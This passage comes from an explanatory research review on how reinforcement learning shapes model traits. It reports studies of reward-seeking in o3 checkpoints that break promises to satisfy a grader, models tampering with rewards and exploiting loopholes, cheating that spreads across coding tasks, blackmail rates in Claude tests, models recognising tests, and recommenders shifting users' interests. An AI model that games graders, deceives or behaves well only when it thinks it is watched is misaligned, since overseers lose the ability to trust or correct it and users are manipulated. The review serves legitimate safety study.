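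The researchers identified two causes. The first is the outer loop's longer time horizon. Agents again cooperated when the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over several rounds, but not when the total covered only one round. The second is that cooperation tends to coincide with high reward, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round. This correlation can mislead even an agent without an outer loop. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent, also with a discount factor of zero, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

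A supervised test gave a similar result. A network had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, but a prediction above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in the next round. With ordinary training, networks predicted close to zero, as intended. With population-based training, they often predicted above 0.5, which made the current prediction worse but later ones easier.

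The researchers also simulated a news service in which showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on whether they liked what they saw. Over 20 runs, using population-based training as an outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Only recommenders with an accuracy above 60% caused this extra change. Less accurate ones caused less change than those trained without an outer loop, so testing only weak recommenders would have made the outer loop look safe.

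To reduce the unwanted behaviour, the researchers moved each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent benefited from any reward it gave up. In the two simple tests, this reduced the behaviour to near the level of ordinary training, although small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method did not work well in the news simulation.

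Designers of meta-reinforcement learning systems deliberately create the same kind of incentive when they train agents to maximise return across episodes. An agent in a maze gives up reward in its first episode to learn a map that will help it later. If the maze resets completely, only the agent's memory can carry the benefit forward. A kitchen or a group of users doesn't reset completely, so an agent there could also increase its later reward by changing the environment. Both kinds of gain count equally towards the objective. Designers who want only the gains from memory have to make the resets complete or penalise changes to the environment.

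### Reward-seeking during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues looked for an unintended strategy in o3, an OpenAI language model. They used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

A reward-seeker is hard to identify when its grader rewards what its developers want. The researchers therefore made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on artificial documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, the two preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often they broke it.

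| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so random variation in the tests can't explain the change.

The later model might simply have absorbed the documents better. To check, the researchers used preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 evaluations. The model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a disagreement between two other parties, the later checkpoints' choices changed comparatively little. This suggests the model had become more responsive to graders in particular.

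The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it, so the increase is not an inevitable result of reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues also compared another model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat, so training that rewards cheating is one way to produce reward-seeking.

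Reward-seeking also undermines the earlier calculation, which assumed that the tests were independent. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code the user preferred. If a model behaves well because it recognises tests, all of its successes have the same cause, so passing 300 tests would give no assurance about its behaviour when it believes nobody is testing it.

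Meta-reinforcement learning in the strict sense requires an outer loop that trains an agent to adapt across a distribution of tasks. RL², AdA, METTA, LaMer and ORBIT fit that definition, but o3 and the agents of Krueger and colleagues do not. Krueger and colleagues used an outer loop, but for one task at a time. The o3 run covered many tasks, but Højmark and colleagues present it as ordinary reinforcement learning, with no reward for improving over repeated attempts. o3 would count under the looser view that any varied training of a model with memory produces a learner. The tests of AdA, LaMer and ORBIT measured success at the task and included no cases where the grader rewarded something the user didn't want, so they can't show whether strict meta-reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more or less likely.

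### Varied training and general strategies

More varied training tasks can make an agent learn rather than memorise, but they may also favour reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward.

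The growth formula from the Beam report helps show why. Suppose a model trains on several environments, each with its own trick that earns a high reward. At first, the model uses each trick in 1% of its attempts in that trick's environment. A general strategy, working out what the grader rewards, earns just as much, but the model starts out using it in only 0.01% of attempts. Training reinforces each trick only in its own environment, but reinforces the general strategy in all of them.

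If the total number of batches is fixed, each trick gets a tenth of the practice when there are ten environments and a thousandth when there are 1,000. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier example, the tricks become common before the general strategy if there are fewer than about 93 environments, and after it if there are more. If the general strategy starts ten times rarer, this threshold is about ten times higher.

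*Physics of RL*, which analyses a similar toy model, also finds that enough variety can make up for a low starting probability of reward-seeking. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, as in the example above. These predictions come from simplified models. The o3 results don't test them directly, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run and did not vary the range of tasks.

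The argument also applies to good strategies as well as harmful ones. Varied training would strengthen honesty if every environment rewarded it. But a grader can reward a dishonest answer by mistake, which favours a reward-seeking model over an honest one. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four games with deliberate loopholes, such as a chance to tamper with the reward, and found that the models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to. Varied training is therefore safer when the graders are accurate, and adding many poorly checked environments could strengthen the wrong strategy.

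### How far intended traits spread

Designers also want good behaviour to spread beyond the training tasks, but the results are mixed. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude in scenarios that gave it a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They first tried to stop its misbehaviour by training it on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant always behaved well. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in the tests after training on different data.

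| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with better explanations of the choice | About 29 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of those explanations | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

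Examples of the right action in almost the same situation removed only about a third of the misbehaviour, so coverage alone was far from enough. Examples that also explained the reasons for the action removed most of the misbehaviour.

The last row is better evidence that good behaviour can spread, because in those examples the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Much of its success came from having Claude rewrite each answer in the data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

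Training a model on scenarios like those in a test can make the test a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though this material looked nothing like the tests. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

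Jagadeesh and colleagues report wider transfer from reinforcement learning itself. They replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They then compared it with a model that had the same amount of training, using 53 evaluations that it had not been trained on. It did better on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the decline was significant on 3. When they limited the new conversations to health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of cheating in code.

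Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their artificial training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. Earlier training may also matter. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same training in good behaviour, but the models ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

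Unwanted traits also spread more in some models than in others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was unexpectedly hard to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning, using about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. GPT-OSS models carried cheating over from one problem to another much more readily than Qwen 3 models, which tended not to. Samyani and Jozdien also saw good traits spread most clearly in GPT-OSS, so some models may generalise more from their training, whether it teaches them to behave well or badly.
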